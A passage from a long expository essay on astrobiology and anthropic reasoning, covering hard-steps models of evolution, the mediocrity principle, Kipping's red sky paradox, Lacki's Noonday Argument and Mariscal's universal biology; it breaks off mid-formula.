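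They defend their high limit by arguing that some transitions may have needed many unlikely things to happen together. If a transition required 80 independent on-or-off features to be right at the same time, a random trial would succeed about once in 10^24 attempts. They also calculate that, with three transitions, the limit on how long each typically takes would have to be about 40 billion years or less to give even a 10% probability that intelligence arises on more than one in ten Earth-like planets. They consider such a low limit unrealistic, and it is hard to justify. But a limit of 10^10 billion years is just as hard to justify, so the extreme figures in the table deserve little weight.

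Kipping used similar dates to get his odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence is rare. He treated the whole path from the first life to humans as one step, and his prior gives much less weight to very small probabilities, which helps explain the difference.

### A pace set by the Earth

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. Carter could think of nothing that would have delayed our arrival, but geologists can point to oxygen, which was too scarce for us during most of the Earth's history.

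The air had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. It then probably held between 1% and 10% of the present amount for a very long time, and it settled near the modern level only about 400 million years ago. Cells with nuclei probably needed no more than 0.4% of the present amount to evolve, and animals perhaps needed 0.1% to 1%. Humans need over half of the present amount, judging by the highest permanent settlements, and an open fire needs about 88%. People could not have lived on Earth for roughly the first 91% of its history.

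Whether humans arrived late depends on when the window for them opened as well as when it will close. If it opened 0.4 billion years ago and will close in 0.9 billion years, we arrived in the first third of it. Carter's formula then gives n = 0.4, where n is the number of hard steps, so the date of our arrival no longer suggests any hard steps after the window opened.

This explanation works only if the rise of oxygen was likely. In 2007, Carter argued that organisms caused the rise by burying carbon, after the evolution of sex had made them more diverse. On that view, the window opened late because a hard step came late. Mills and colleagues reply that in some models, oxygen inevitably rises once photosynthesis has evolved, although the first rise could have taken 100,000 years or hundreds of millions. The rise may have required slow changes in the Earth's crust and volcanoes as the planet's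 interior cooled. They accept that if the rise was improbable, a version of the hard-steps model still works, with geological steps in place of biological ones.

Even if oxygen builds up at a predictable pace, it would be a coincidence that this takes a time comparable to the Sun's lifetime, because nobody knows of a link between the two. But Carter rejected coincidence only because it seemed unlikely in advance, and he was prepared to reconsider if evidence ruled out the alternatives. If geologists could show that a planet like the Earth needs about 4 billion years to build up enough oxygen, we would not need a selection effect to explain our late arrival.

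Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the last two transitions were impossible until oxygen levels had risen and vertebrates had reached land. Fast transition rates became much more plausible, but the model still gave a probability of over 60% that the chance of intelligence arising is below one in 10^12. Since the waits in this version are short, this pessimistic result comes largely from the prior. The team objects that other models must also explain why cells with nuclei took so long to evolve, which a late rise to modern oxygen levels cannot do.

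### Innovations that seem to have happened once

Besides timing, uniqueness is a reason for thinking that some steps were hard. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, but all organisms whose cells have nuclei descend from one ancestor that had them, and all animals descend from one ancestral animal. John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed in 1986 that a hard step must have happened only once. Biologists have often taken such uniqueness as a sign that a step was improbable.

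The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij argued in 2006 that the apparent uniqueness of some evolutionary innovations may be an illusion. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, he reviewed 23 innovations that others had thought unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language. He found that they tended to be much older than innovations known to have evolved repeatedly, as we would expect if evidence of repetition disappears with time. Vermeij also looked at groups that had fairly recently evolved a repeated innovation, such as a tooth on the shell that predatory snails use. Between 50% and 75% of those with a fossil record had five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily die out and leave no trace.

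Mills and colleagues give the example of a cell that took in a photosynthesizing bacterium more than a billion years ago. The bacterium's descendants became the chloroplasts in plant cells. An amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired a different bacterium in the same way about 100 million years ago, although biologists long believed that this had happened only once. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the innovation had happened twice.

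Lost lineages may not be the whole explanation. In 2026, Vermeij and Tracy Thomson counted 96 unique traits in molluscs. UC Davis' *Evolution of New Physical Traits in Mollusks Has Declined* reports that 46 arose in the group's first 96 million years, while the other 50 arose over the next 444 million. Mollusc shells fossilize well, so missing fossils are probably not the only reason for the early burst. Vermeij now says that events in the earliest stages are unique and that repetition comes later.

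His 2006 paper offered a second explanation, in which the first lineage to acquire an innovation takes the available resources and keeps out latecomers. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, modelled this for the ability to live on light, which has evolved exactly twice. One system uses chlorophyll and has large machinery that gets a lot of energy from each unit of light, so it does better in dim conditions. The other uses retinal, a pigment attached to a single small protein, and gets more energy per unit of protein in bright light. Together they do well at every light level, so a new system, which would start out inefficient, would lose to both even if it had been easy to evolve.

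A latecomer can also fail because its predecessors changed the environment. Life probably began without oxygen, and photosynthesis then added it to the air, so the conditions for life to start again no longer exist. *The Cosmic Zoo* includes this among its models of evolution as "pulling up the ladder".

Because of these mechanisms, the fact that an innovation happened only once is weaker evidence that it was hard. If the first success always prevents a second, we will see one success whether the innovation was easy or hard, so the Bayes factor is 1. But the mechanisms do not show that any particular innovation was easy. Living on light evolved twice, which is the best evidence that it was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Biologists have no comparable second case for cells with nuclei. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* defends the traditional view that some innovations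 happened only once because so many factors had to come together.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) discuss the reassessment in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, but still argue for two great obstacles, the genetic code and symbolic language. A cell reads its genes with molecular machinery, and the genes contain the instructions for building that machinery. The genes and the machinery are useless without each other, so they had to develop together. Prokopenko and colleagues think language posed a similar problem, and conjecture that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads past either obstacle.

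This is a reason to expect difficulty that does not depend on uniqueness, but it does not provide a probability. The dates do not particularly support it either. If LUCA already had the genetic code 4.2 billion years ago, the two steps were at least 4.2 billion years apart. Two points chosen at random on a timeline of 5.3 billion years would be at least that far apart only about 4% of the time, or 10% if the timeline is 6.2 billion years long.

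### Evidence that could decide between the models

A second independent origin would be the clearest evidence against a hard step. Examples would be an organism that does not descend from LUCA, or a fossil of a cell with a nucleus that came from a separate merger of simpler cells. Mills and colleagues suggest that some puzzling fossils between 2.5 and 0.5 billion years old may be such cells. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues agree that finding a second origin would rule out extremely long typical times for the step in question. Failing to find one would prove much less, because extinction or competition could have removed the evidence.

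Learning that known innovations happened earlier would be less useful. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that even 3-billion-year-old fossils of cells with nuclei would not rule out a typical time of over 1,000 billion years for such cells to evolve.

Geologists could test whether the environment set the pace of evolution by finding out what each innovation required and when the Earth first provided it. If innovations repeatedly appeared soon after conditions allowed them, the environment probably did set the pace. If they appeared after long and irregular delays, chance would be a better explanation. Animals are a disputed case because some estimates suggest there was enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years before their first fossils, while others suggest there was barely enough until about the time they evolved.

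Experiments can help establish the requirements. Mills and colleagues describe one in which researchers grew clusters of yeast at different oxygen levels. The clusters became much larger with no oxygen and with 72% of the present level, but stayed closer to their original size at 27%. A little oxygen may therefore have hindered the evolution of large bodies. But the ancestors of animals probably had whip-like tails that could move water past their cells, so they may not have had the same problem as yeast.

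Planets around other stars would provide another test of the hard-steps model. Red dwarf stars last for about a trillion years, about 200 times as long as the Earth's habitable window. The chance of completing n hard steps grows as Tⁿ, where T is the time available, so with four steps, an equally suitable planet around a red dwarf would be 200^4, or 1.6 billion, times as likely to produce observers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that something makes these planets at least 10,000 times less hospitable than the Earth. If astronomers found that they were just as hospitable, supporters of the model would have to explain why we orbit a star like the Sun. Without hard steps, the extra time would matter much less, because evolution would usually produce observers within a few billion years.

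## The assumption that Earth is typical

The mediocrity principle is the assumption that Earth and its life are typical of their kind. It leads us to expect that we would orbit a more common kind of star than the Sun, and without that expectation, our orbiting a star like the Sun would not be puzzling. Astronomers also call this assumption the Copernican principle, because Copernicus moved Earth from the centre of the universe, but they use that name for several claims that need different evidence.

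### Three claims with one name

The cosmologist Hermann Bondi, who formulated the Copernican principle in 1952, wrote that Earth is not in a "central, specially favored position". Others use the name for the claim that Earth is in effect a random draw from all inhabited planets, or for the claim that life on Earth resembles most life elsewhere.

Earth's location is ordinary, but Earth may still be the only planet with life. Its location also doesn't tell us how we came to be observing it. We could only find ourselves on a planet with life, so Earth is not a random sample of all planets. Even a planet chosen at random might not resemble most others if planets vary widely.

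The evidence for Bondi's claim is good, but it concerns very large scales. Di Lauro (2024), in *Theoretical and empirical issues of the Mediocrity Principle*, points out that matter looks evenly spread only across regions much larger than a cluster of galaxies. On smaller scales matter is clumped, and a planet is a very unusual place compared with the nearly empty space around it. Evenness on the largest scales is therefore no reason to expect life to be evenly spread or similar everywhere.

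Past correct guesses from a single example don't show that Earth is typical either. In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping (2025) lists several that astronomers made, such as Galileo's that the stars are suns and Kant's that there are other galaxies. But in 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid reasoned in much the same way about the other planets. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they have inhabitants because, like Earth, they orbit the Sun, get their light from it and obey the same law of gravity, and some have moons. Nobody has found any inhabitants. As Di Lauro explains, Reid needed a general rule that planets with these features have life, and his only evidence for the rule was Earth. The other planets also differ from Earth in many more ways than Reid listed.

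### Is extrapolating from Earth the neutral course?

People who extrapolate from life on Earth are often accused of geocentrism, but von Hegner (2024) argues in *Terrestrial Life in Light of the Copernican Principle* that the accusation applies instead to those who expect alien life to be different. If life elsewhere is different from ours, he reasons, then ours is a special kind of life, and under the Copernican principle we should not assume that we are special.

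He illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose 100 million planets in the galaxy have life, and that life takes four fundamentally different forms. The most common form lives on 80 million of the planets, and the others live on 10 million, 6 million and 4 million. If we pick one of these planets at random, it has an 80% chance of having the most common form, so it is sensible to guess that Earth has that form too.

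The arithmetic is right, but most of the conclusion depends on the numbers used. If the four forms had 28, 26, 24 and 22 million planets, the most common form would still be the best single guess, but that guess would be wrong 72% of the time. Von Hegner says that the principle holds whatever the actual figures are. This is true of the claim that Earth is more likely to have the most common form than any other given form, but not of the claim that most life is like ours.

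The example also treats Earth as a random draw from planets with life, but we could only have found ourselves on a planet with observers. Suppose the most common form of life produces observers on one in a million of its planets, the rarest does so on one in a thousand, and the other two never do. Then 80 planets would have observers of the most common form and 4,000 would have observers of the rarest, so about 98% of planets with observers would have the rarest form of life.

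A critic can reject extrapolation from Earth without believing that alien life is different, because not knowing is reason enough. von Hegner accepts that the principle that Earth is typical is a heuristic, not a law of nature, and that life on Earth may turn out to be rare. He also argues that bacteria and archaea are about as simple as life can be, so life of their kind should arise most easily. That is a better argument, but it relies on chemistry and doesn't depend on the principle.

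In 1961, the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner similarly adopted the working hypothesis that our planetary system and civilization are "about average". He thought an estimate made this way was very likely to be right. Di Lauro objects that nobody can justify this before there is evidence, and uses an argument from the philosopher André Kukla. If we have no idea whether there is life beyond Earth, we might give "yes" and "no" a probability of 1/2 each. If we instead consider two particular planets, life could exist on neither, on only the first, on only the second, or on both. Treating these four possibilities as equally probable makes the chance of life beyond Earth 3/4. With ten planets, the same reasoning gives 99.9%, even though we have no new evidence and have only divided up the possibilities differently.

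Kukla's argument is less of a problem for von Hegner, who assumes that alien life exists and asks what it is like. But he also has to decide what counts as one form of life. Ours is quite likely to be the most common form if it includes every organism made of cells, but it may be unique if it includes only organisms that share our genetic code.

### Smaller planets and heavier aliens

The cosmologist Fergus Simpson accepts that we are a random draw, but concludes that Earth is probably not typical. More than 98% of people live in a country with a larger population than the median country, so someone who knows nothing about their country should expect it to be one of the larger ones. In *The Size Distribution of Inhabited Planets* (2015), he applies the same reasoning to planets. A random individual is more likely to come from a planet that produces many individuals, so most inhabited planets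 probably produce fewer than ours.

Suppose half of all civilizations live on planets the size of Earth and half on planets with twice its radius. The larger planets have four times the surface area, so if population density is the same on both, they hold 80% of all individuals but only half of the civilizations.

In general, the number of individuals that a civilization ever produces is its average population, x, times how long it lasts, divided by the average lifespan, R. Simpson compares us with a civilization that exists now, such as our nearest neighbour. Long-lasting civilizations are more likely to be around at any given time, so how long they last cancels out. For any feature θ, such as a planet's radius, this leaves

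share of individuals with θ ∝ share of civilizations with θ × average of x/R.

Simpson assumes that a planet's population is proportional to its surface area, and so to the square of its radius. He doesn't know how much inhabited planets vary in size, so he tries a range of possibilities. If they vary little, he is 95% confident that a randomly chosen inhabited planet has a radius below 1.2 times Earth's. If they vary more, the limit falls to 0.9. It rises to 1.4 if planets with less than half of Earth's radius cannot keep enough atmosphere for a water cycle.

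The effect is reversed for body size, because large animals need more food, so fewer of them can live in the same area, and they live longer, so fewer are born in a given time. Simpson estimates that population falls as the 3/4 power of body mass and that lifespan rises as the 1/4 power, so a species ten times as heavy produces about a tenth as many individuals in the same time. Humans, at 70 kg, are therefore probably one of the lighter and more populous intelligent species. He calculates that the median body mass among intelligent species is 314 kg, similar to a polar bear's.

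That figure depends heavily on how much intelligent species vary in mass. Simpson takes his lower limit for this variation from the seven species of great ape and his upper limit from animals in general. The next table shows the results of his scaling rule for several values in this range, assuming that a human weighs as much as the median individual.

| About two thirds of species are within this factor of the median mass | Median mass of intelligent species |
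|---|---|
| 1.6 | 90 kg |
| 2.7 | 190 kg |
| 7.4 | 3,800 kg |
| 20 | 570,000 kg |

Across Simpson's range, the typical alien's weight runs from about that of a large man to over five times that of the heaviest dinosaurs. We cannot learn from one species how much species vary, so his polar-bear-sized estimate comes mostly from the way he averages over that range. The conclusion that the typical alien is heavier than a human is more reliable than any estimate of how much heavier, provided that heavier species produce fewer individuals. Simpson notes that intelligence could upset this relationship, because technology can support larger populations but can also lengthen lives.

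He extends the result to planets with only primitive life by arguing that large planets have more species and environments and so are more likely to produce intelligence. If the chance of producing intelligence is proportional to radius, his limit for the more varied case falls from 0.9 to 0.2 Earth radii. Nearly all inhabited worlds would then be smaller than Jupiter's moon Europa. The limit rises to 1.2 Earth radii once he excludes worlds too small for a water cycle, so it depends much more on what we know about atmospheres than on Earth's size.

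In *Bayesian evidence for the prevalence of waterworlds* (2016), Simpson applies the method to oceans. He argues that planets with more habitable land should have more observers living on it, so Earth probably has more land than most habitable planets. *What to make of the Earth's curiously intermediate land fraction?* (2026) objects that he considers only one model of this selection effect and counts only observers who live on land. Simpson had already addressed the second point, arguing that the numbers of land and ocean observers are very unlikely to be similar, so finding ourselves on land suggests that most observers live there. That inference assumes that we are typical, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts this.

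### Why is our sky not red?

About three quarters of all stars are red dwarfs, which are smaller, cooler and longer-lived than the Sun. Sun-like stars, narrowly defined, make up only about 7%. In *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star* (2017), Jacob Haqq-Misra and colleagues concluded that our position around one of the rarer stars is not an improbable anomaly. In *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (2021), Kipping thinks they were wrong to multiply a planet's chance of producing observers by its star's lifetime. By that method, if the chance is 5% around a Sun-like star, it would be an impossible 500% around a star that lives 100 times as long.

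He avoids this by giving intelligence a constant rate, k, as Spiegel and Turner did for the origin of life. The chance that it arises within a time T is then 1 − e^(−kT), which never exceeds 1. If n is the number of stars of each kind, with S for Sun-like stars (broadly defined) and M for red dwarfs, the chance that a planet with intelligent life orbits a Sun-like star is

n_S(1 − e^(−kT_S)) ÷ [n_S(1 − e^(−kT_S)) + n_M(1 − e^(−kT_M))].

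Red dwarfs are about five times as numerous and live about 20 times as long, for an average of 651 billion years against 31 billion. If intelligence arises quickly, it arises everywhere, the lifetimes stop mattering, and the chance is 1 in 6. If it arises slowly, each star's chance is proportional to its lifetime, and the result is

31 ÷ (31 + 5 × 651) ≈ 1 in 100.

Kipping considers four explanations for why we orbit a Sun-like star and not a red dwarf. We could be lucky. Intelligence could arise about 100 times more slowly around red dwarfs. Their planets could be suitable for life for less than a fifth as long as those of Sun-like stars, perhaps because young red dwarfs are bright enough to boil away the oceans. Or red dwarfs could have fewer habitable planets. Astronomers cannot yet check this last explanation because the estimates for Sun-like stars range from about one Earth-sized planet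 at mild temperatures per hundred stars to more than one per star. For red dwarfs, one survey found such planets around 16% of stars.

The sequel adds a second oddity, which is that we live in the first 0.1% of the roughly 10 trillion years that stars will shine. Kipping simulated a million stars and compared several models of which ones could host observers at each date. A model in which stars below some minimum mass never have observers did about 1,600 times better than one in which every star could have them for as long as it shone. His most cautious estimate, with 95% confidence, is that stars below 0.34 solar masses produce no observers, which rules out about two thirds of all stars.

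Much of the factor of 1,600 comes from assuming that planets stay habitable for trillions of years. Kipping also tested a model in which small stars can have observers but planets become uninhabitable at some unknown age. It did only 33 times worse than the minimum-mass model, and almost 50 times better than luck. He thinks that planets probably become uninhabitable after about 10 billion years, as their geological activity stops. It is therefore more sensible to compare the minimum-mass model with this one, and the evidence against observers around red dwarfs is then much weaker than a factor of 1,600.

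The earlier paper's figure of 1 in 100 also requires us to treat ourselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live, around any star. If we count only the observers who have existed so far, the long lives of red dwarfs are irrelevant, because the universe is 13.8 billion years old and no red dwarf has had longer than that to produce observers. Our chance of orbiting a Sun-like star is then close to 1 in 6, even if intelligence arises slowly.

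Choosing which oddities to explain is also a problem. Kipping warns against going through every peculiarity of Earth, and chooses our star and the time we live in because we know they are unusual. But anyone who checks a hundred unrelated features of an ordinary planet should expect to find about one that occurs on only 1 planet in 100.

### Sampling people, species or planets

Simpson's results depend on treating each of us as a random individual. If we sampled planets instead, Earth would be equally likely to be larger or smaller than the median inhabited planet. If we sampled species, we would have no reason to think that most intelligent species are heavier than we are.

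Brewer and colleagues argue that the assumption of typicality should apply to individuals rather than planets or civilizations, because each person has their own memories and circumstances to reason from. This makes a large difference to the red sky paradox. Suppose there are five red-dwarf civilizations for every one around a Sun-like star, but each of the five has a billion members and the sixth has 100 billion. Then 95% of individuals see a yellow sun, although only one civilization in six has one. Our yellow sun may therefore show only that civilizations around such stars have larger populations. Simpson suggests that red dwarfs might support fewer individuals because they give off most of their light as infrared, which could leave less usable energy.

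The choice between counting individuals and counting civilizations can also depend on who needs to be right. The rule "my country is larger than the median" is correct for over 98% of people but only half of countries. Similarly, if every civilization printed one textbook saying that most inhabited planets are smaller than its own, about half of the textbooks would be wrong, even though most readers would have a correct one. Counting individuals seems better for someone reasoning from their own situation, but it makes any conclusion about alien planets depend on the size of alien populations, and we have no data on those.

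In *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), Simpson defends the idea that we are a random draw. He argues that you are probably an ordinary human, so your chance of having been born in a given country is proportional to its population. If humans had colonized other planets, you would weight those planets by population too. He then asks why it should matter if the other populations had evolved independently. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki object that no observations support the assumption that we are typical of any class of observers.

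Whether we know that the populations exist matters more than where they came from. People who wonder which country they were born in can look up the population of every country, but the existence and size of alien populations are themselves in dispute.

### From typicality to solipsism

In *The Noonday Argument*, the astronomer Brian Lacki shows where this reasoning leads if nothing limits it. In the parable that gives the paper its title, a student asks a teacher how many people are yet to be born. The teacher reasons that about 109 billion people have been born so far. If another 109 billion followed, we would be at the exact centre of history, and Copernicus taught us that we are not at the centre. The teacher concludes with 95% confidence that the number still to come is not between 98 and 119 billion.

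This is a parody of the Doomsday Argument, which holds that humanity will probably not last long, since otherwise we would be unusually early humans. Both arguments treat our place in history as a random draw. The teacher excludes a different 5% of the possibilities, and we could exclude any other 5% in the same way.

The more serious version of the Doomsday Argument uses the self-sampling assumption. If N people ever live, the chance of being any particular one of them is 1/N, so the evidence favours theories with fewer people. Lacki points out that there is no reason to apply this only to future people. Solipsism is the theory that you are the only conscious being and everyone else is an illusion. Suppose you give it a prior of one in a billion. If other people are real, your chance of being you is about 1 in 100 billion (10^11). If solipsism is true, it is 1. The posterior is

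10^−9 ÷ (10^−9 + 10^−11) ≈ 99%.

The assumption that we are not special would then make you almost certain, without meeting anyone else, that you are the only conscious being. Lacki also applies the argument to moments of experience instead of people. If each moment lasts 100 seconds, an average life contains about 3 million of them, and the same reasoning would also lead you to doubt that you existed this morning.

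One way out is to ask which person is supposed to be the only conscious one. Before you take into account who you are, it could be any of the 10^11 people, so the prior of 10^−9 has to be divided among them, leaving 10^−20 for the version in which it is you. That version now scores 10^−20 × 1, against roughly 1 × 10^−11 for the theory that everyone is real, so the probability of solipsism is back to one in a billion.

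The same step matters for the red sky. Kipping's models include universes where only Sun-like stars have observers, but none where only red dwarfs do, because we orbit the Sun and that rules them out. Suppose that before looking at the sky, you thought there was a 10% chance that only one of the two kinds of star has observers. Suppose also that if both kinds do, 1 observer in 100 has a yellow sun. If you split the 10% equally between the two kinds, seeing a yellow sun makes it about 85% probable that only Sun-like stars have observers. If you split it in proportion to the number of observers, with 1 part in 100 for Sun-like stars, that probability is 10%. The Bayes factor is 100 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the prior, and Kipping leaves the choice of priors to philosophers.

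### When the assumption is legitimate

Lacki accepts some appeals to typicality. Suppose an urn is equally likely to contain one ball or ten, numbered from 1, and you draw ball number 1. This was certain if the urn held one ball and had a 1 in 10 chance if it held ten, so the probability that there is only one ball rises from 1/2 to 10/11. This inference is uncontroversial because you would have existed and drawn a ball however many there were, and you could have drawn a different one.

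Lacki's other example is the discovery of life on the nearest habitable planet orbiting another star. Like any fair sample, it would be strong evidence that life is common. Astronomers would have chosen the planet because it was close, which has nothing to do with whether it has life, and the number of astronomers on Earth doesn't depend on how common life is elsewhere.

We were not assigned to Earth by a random draw that could have put us on some other planet, and theories about alien life disagree about how many other observers there are. Treating Earth as typical is therefore safest for features that don't affect whether observers arise or how many there are. The handedness of amino acids is probably one of these, since mirror-image organisms should be just as capable of evolving into observers. A planet's size, the kind of star it orbits and the date do affect the number of observers,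 so we need a theory of how each one does before we can learn anything about them from our own case.

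## Features of life that follow from general laws

We can predict some things about alien life without treating Earth as a sample. A physicist can use the law of gravity to work out how a stone would fall on a planet nobody has visited, whether or not it resembles ours. If a feature of life on Earth follows from such a law, we can expect it wherever the law applies. Carlos Mariscal calls the study of these features universal biology, and he proposes a test for identifying them in his chapter of the book edited by Dick.

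### Mariscal's six grounds

The test is what the justification for a generalization assumes. Mariscal distinguishes six kinds of justification, ordered roughly from most to least general. The table gives a claim about trees for each.

| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| Logic and mathematics | If trees leave fewer than one surviving offspring each on average, their numbers fall |
| Natural law | A tree cannot store more energy than it takes in |
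| Evolutionary principle | If taller trees leave more offspring, and offspring inherit height, trees get taller over the generations |
| Initial conditions | Trunks have to be strong enough for Earth's gravity |
| Historical accident | The cells of trees read the triplet UUU as phenylalanine |
| Present state | A fig tree sets no seed where the wasp that pollinates it is absent |

Most claims rest on several grounds, and a claim applies only as widely as the least general of them. Two claims can therefore be true of the same organisms on Earth and still differ in scope. Mariscal (2014), in *Universal Biology*, compares the claim that all organisms have a membrane made of a double layer of lipids with the claim that they all have a physical boundary. Water attracts one end of a lipid molecule and repels the other, so lipids in water form a double layer by themselves. This explanation holds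 only in water. Organisms need a boundary because their contents would otherwise drift away, which is true in any liquid. We should therefore expect any organisms in a lake of methane to have boundaries, but not this kind of membrane.

A claim counts as universal biology only if it relies on evolution but not on historical accidents. The scarcity of large predators is a good candidate. If each level of a food chain passes on a tenth of its energy, 1,000 units of energy in plants support 100 units in grazers and 10 in the animals that eat them. The fraction may differ on another planet, but it cannot exceed one.

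This approach avoids Cleland's doubts about which features are essential to life, because it concerns only what causes a feature. But a justification can depend on a fact about Earth that nobody has noticed. Mariscal accepts that some claims in universal biology will be wrong, as in any science.

### Does heredity have to be digital?

The genetic code fails the test if it is a frozen accident, since a separate origin of life could have produced a different code. Mariscal thinks digital heredity may pass, because errors accumulate when organisms make analog copies of analog copies.

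Suppose an organism records a trait as a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the concentration of a chemical, and each copy adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The errors add up like the steps of a random walk, so after n generations the typical error is

0.1 × √n.

If an organism stores inherited information as a value between 0 and 1, and each copy adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the accumulated error after 100 generations has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range. If the organism instead uses only the values 0 and 1 and rounds each copy to the nearer one, rounding removes small errors before the next copy. A value is then miscopied only when a single error toward the other value exceeds 0.5, or five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million copies if the errors follow a bell curve.

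This argument has no reference to Earth, but it depends on the assumptions that life has to pass on information accurately for many generations and that analog systems have no other way to correct their errors. The philosophers Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths questioned the second assumption in 1999, suggesting that an analog system with very good proofreading could work. Mariscal replies that an analog proofreader would itself need a proofreader, and so on.

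Some physical systems correct themselves, which weakens his reply. A marble in a bowl, for example, rolls back to the bottom after a small push. *Life's Late Digital Revolution and Why It Matters* describes networks of chemical reactions that likewise return to a stable mixture after a small disturbance. A network can have several stable mixtures, and a large disturbance can move it from one to another. Its descendants then inherit the new mixture, much as they would inherit a mutation. The paper concludes that fully analog systems can evolve adaptively and that they came before digital ones.

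Settling into one of several stable mixtures is a kind of rounding, though, so these networks are better evidence that heredity can work without strings of symbols than that it can work without discrete states. They also have few possible states. *Computational identification of obligatorily autocatalytic replicators embedded in metabolic networks* contrasts the limited heredity of such networks with the practically unlimited heredity of nucleic acids (DNA and RNA). Ten independent chemical switches with two positions each allow 1,024 combinations, while a chain of 100 units drawn from four types allows 4^100, or about 10^60.

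It is also unclear how many such networks can evolve. According to *Self-Reproduction and Darwinian Evolution in Autocatalytic Chemical Reaction Systems*, Vasas and colleagues found that the mixtures in one well-known model did not pass on their composition well enough to evolve. In later work with Stuart Kauffman, they identified conditions under which a different kind of network could evolve.

Mariscal himself also objects that accurate copying is not always an advantage. Offspring that differ from their parents may do better where the environment changes unpredictably, and he mentions RNA viruses as a possible example. Their genes are still digital, so this objection applies to very accurate heredity but not to digital heredity.

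The claim is safest for life that has built up many inherited innovations. The simplest life elsewhere might not have digital heredity, and the earliest life on Earth might not have had it either. Solé, Kempes and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view in *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*. In computer models, droplets without separate instructions can grow and divide, but biologists have never found an organism like that. They conjecture that such droplets could not match the evolutionary potential of cells that carry their information in linear molecules.

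The best evidence that some features of life follow from general laws is that people predicted some of them before anyone knew how DNA works. In 1927, 26 years before biologists discovered the structure of DNA, Nikolai Koltsov proposed that heredity depends on giant double-stranded molecules in which each strand is a template for a new one. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out that a machine that builds copies of itself must use its instructions twice, first following them to build the new machine and then copying them without interpreting them. Cells use their DNA in both ways. Both men reasoned largely from what heredity has to achieve, rather than from molecules they already knew about. But the predictions have been tested on only one kind of life, which shows that linear molecules are a good solution but not that they are the only one.

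The astrobiologist Charles Cockell disagrees with Mariscal about the genetic code. In *The laws of life*, Cockell (2017) suggests that even the code may not be an accident, because it seems to minimize translation errors. But since thousands of other codes would do that equally well, we could expect life on another planet to have a code that limits errors, though not necessarily the same code as ours.

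### From natural selection to cell size

Of the other candidates, natural selection has the most general justification. In *Universality in/of Evolution*, Mariscal (2020) argues that its principles are a matter of logic and would hold even under different laws of physics. If one inherited variant leaves 1% more offspring per generation than another, it becomes about 21,000 times more common relative to its rival after 1,000 generations, whatever the two are made of. But logic does not guarantee that all life has inherited differences that affect reproduction. Richard Dawkins made a stronger claim, predicting that any life we discover will have evolved by some kind of Darwinian selection. This is very plausible for complex organisms, since nobody knows of another natural process that produces intricate adaptations.

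The limit on cell size is nearly as secure. Suppose a round cell of radius r can take in at most k units of food per second through each unit of its surface, and needs m units per second for each unit of its volume. It can feed itself only if

4πr² × k ≥ (4/3)πr³ × m, which means r ≤ 3k/m.

A cell ten times as wide has 100 times the surface but 1,000 times the volume, so each patch of surface has to take in ten times as much. The geometry is the same everywhere, but k and m depend on the cell's chemistry and surroundings, so we cannot calculate how large alien cells can be from the formula alone. The limit applies more to thickness than to overall size, because a long, thread-like cell of radius r has about 2/r units of surface per unit of volume however long it grows. Mariscal applies the limit only to "unassisted" cells, because a cell that pumps or stirs fluid can supply a larger body.

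Life anywhere would need compartments because molecules tend to spread out. Solé and colleagues add that a compartment concentrates the materials an organism needs to copy itself. Life would also need energy, because growth and repair create order, and the second law of thermodynamics requires organisms to produce at least as much disorder in their surroundings.

Solé and colleagues argue that every metabolism must contain cycles of some kind. If chemicals keep turning into one another while the amount of each stays constant, the reactions have to form loops. Otherwise some chemicals would run out and others would pile up. This claim can be mistaken for a stronger one that some astrobiologists have proposed, that all life will use the citric acid cycle, a specific loop of reactions in human cells and many others.

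Some universal limits are too loose to be of much use. Physics sets a minimum energy for copying information. For a genome of L letters drawn from an alphabet of n, copied in a time t at temperature T, the minimum power is

kTL × ln(n) ÷ t,

where k is now Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. A typical bacterium has about 5 million letters of four kinds and can divide in about 1,000 seconds. At 27 °C, it would need at least 3 × 10^−17 watts to copy its genome. Bacteria typically use about 10^−12 watts, some 35,000 times as much, so this minimum rules out very little.

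### Carbon, water and the alternatives

Cockell thinks physics restricts life to a few forms at every scale. A wheel cannot roll over an obstacle higher than its radius, for example, so he expects animals on any planet with rough ground to have legs. A chain of 200 amino acids has about 10^260 possible sequences, yet sections of proteins fold into only a handful of basic shapes. He admits that early life may have settled on a few shapes that worked, but he suspects that thermodynamics favours them.

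His case for carbon is stronger. Carbon atoms bond with many elements, form single, double and triple bonds, and need little energy to swap one bond for another. Silicon, just below carbon in the periodic table, is the most popular alternative, but it is more reactive and worse at forming long, stable chains. It also forms very stable minerals with oxygen, and its reactions on Earth over 4.5 billion years have produced rocks and glass.

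Cockell also cites evidence from beyond Earth. Some meteorites contain amino acids, sugars, the "letters" of the genetic code, and molecules that behave like membrane lipids in water. The silicon in meteorites, by contrast, is nearly all in minerals and glasses. Astronomers have also found complex carbon compounds in interstellar clouds. None of this chemistry descends from LUCA, so the N = 1 problem does not affect it. It shows that the ingredients of carbon-based life are widespread, but it does not rule out life made from other ingredients.

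Mariscal cites a 2004 paper by William Bains, "Many chemistries could be used to build living systems", as a partial rebuttal of the claim that all life is carbon-based. The best argument for exotic chemistry is that Earth is a poor place to test silicon, because it is warm and full of water and oxygen. Whether a compound is too reactive for life depends on the temperature. The rate of a reaction is roughly proportional to

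e^(−E/RT),

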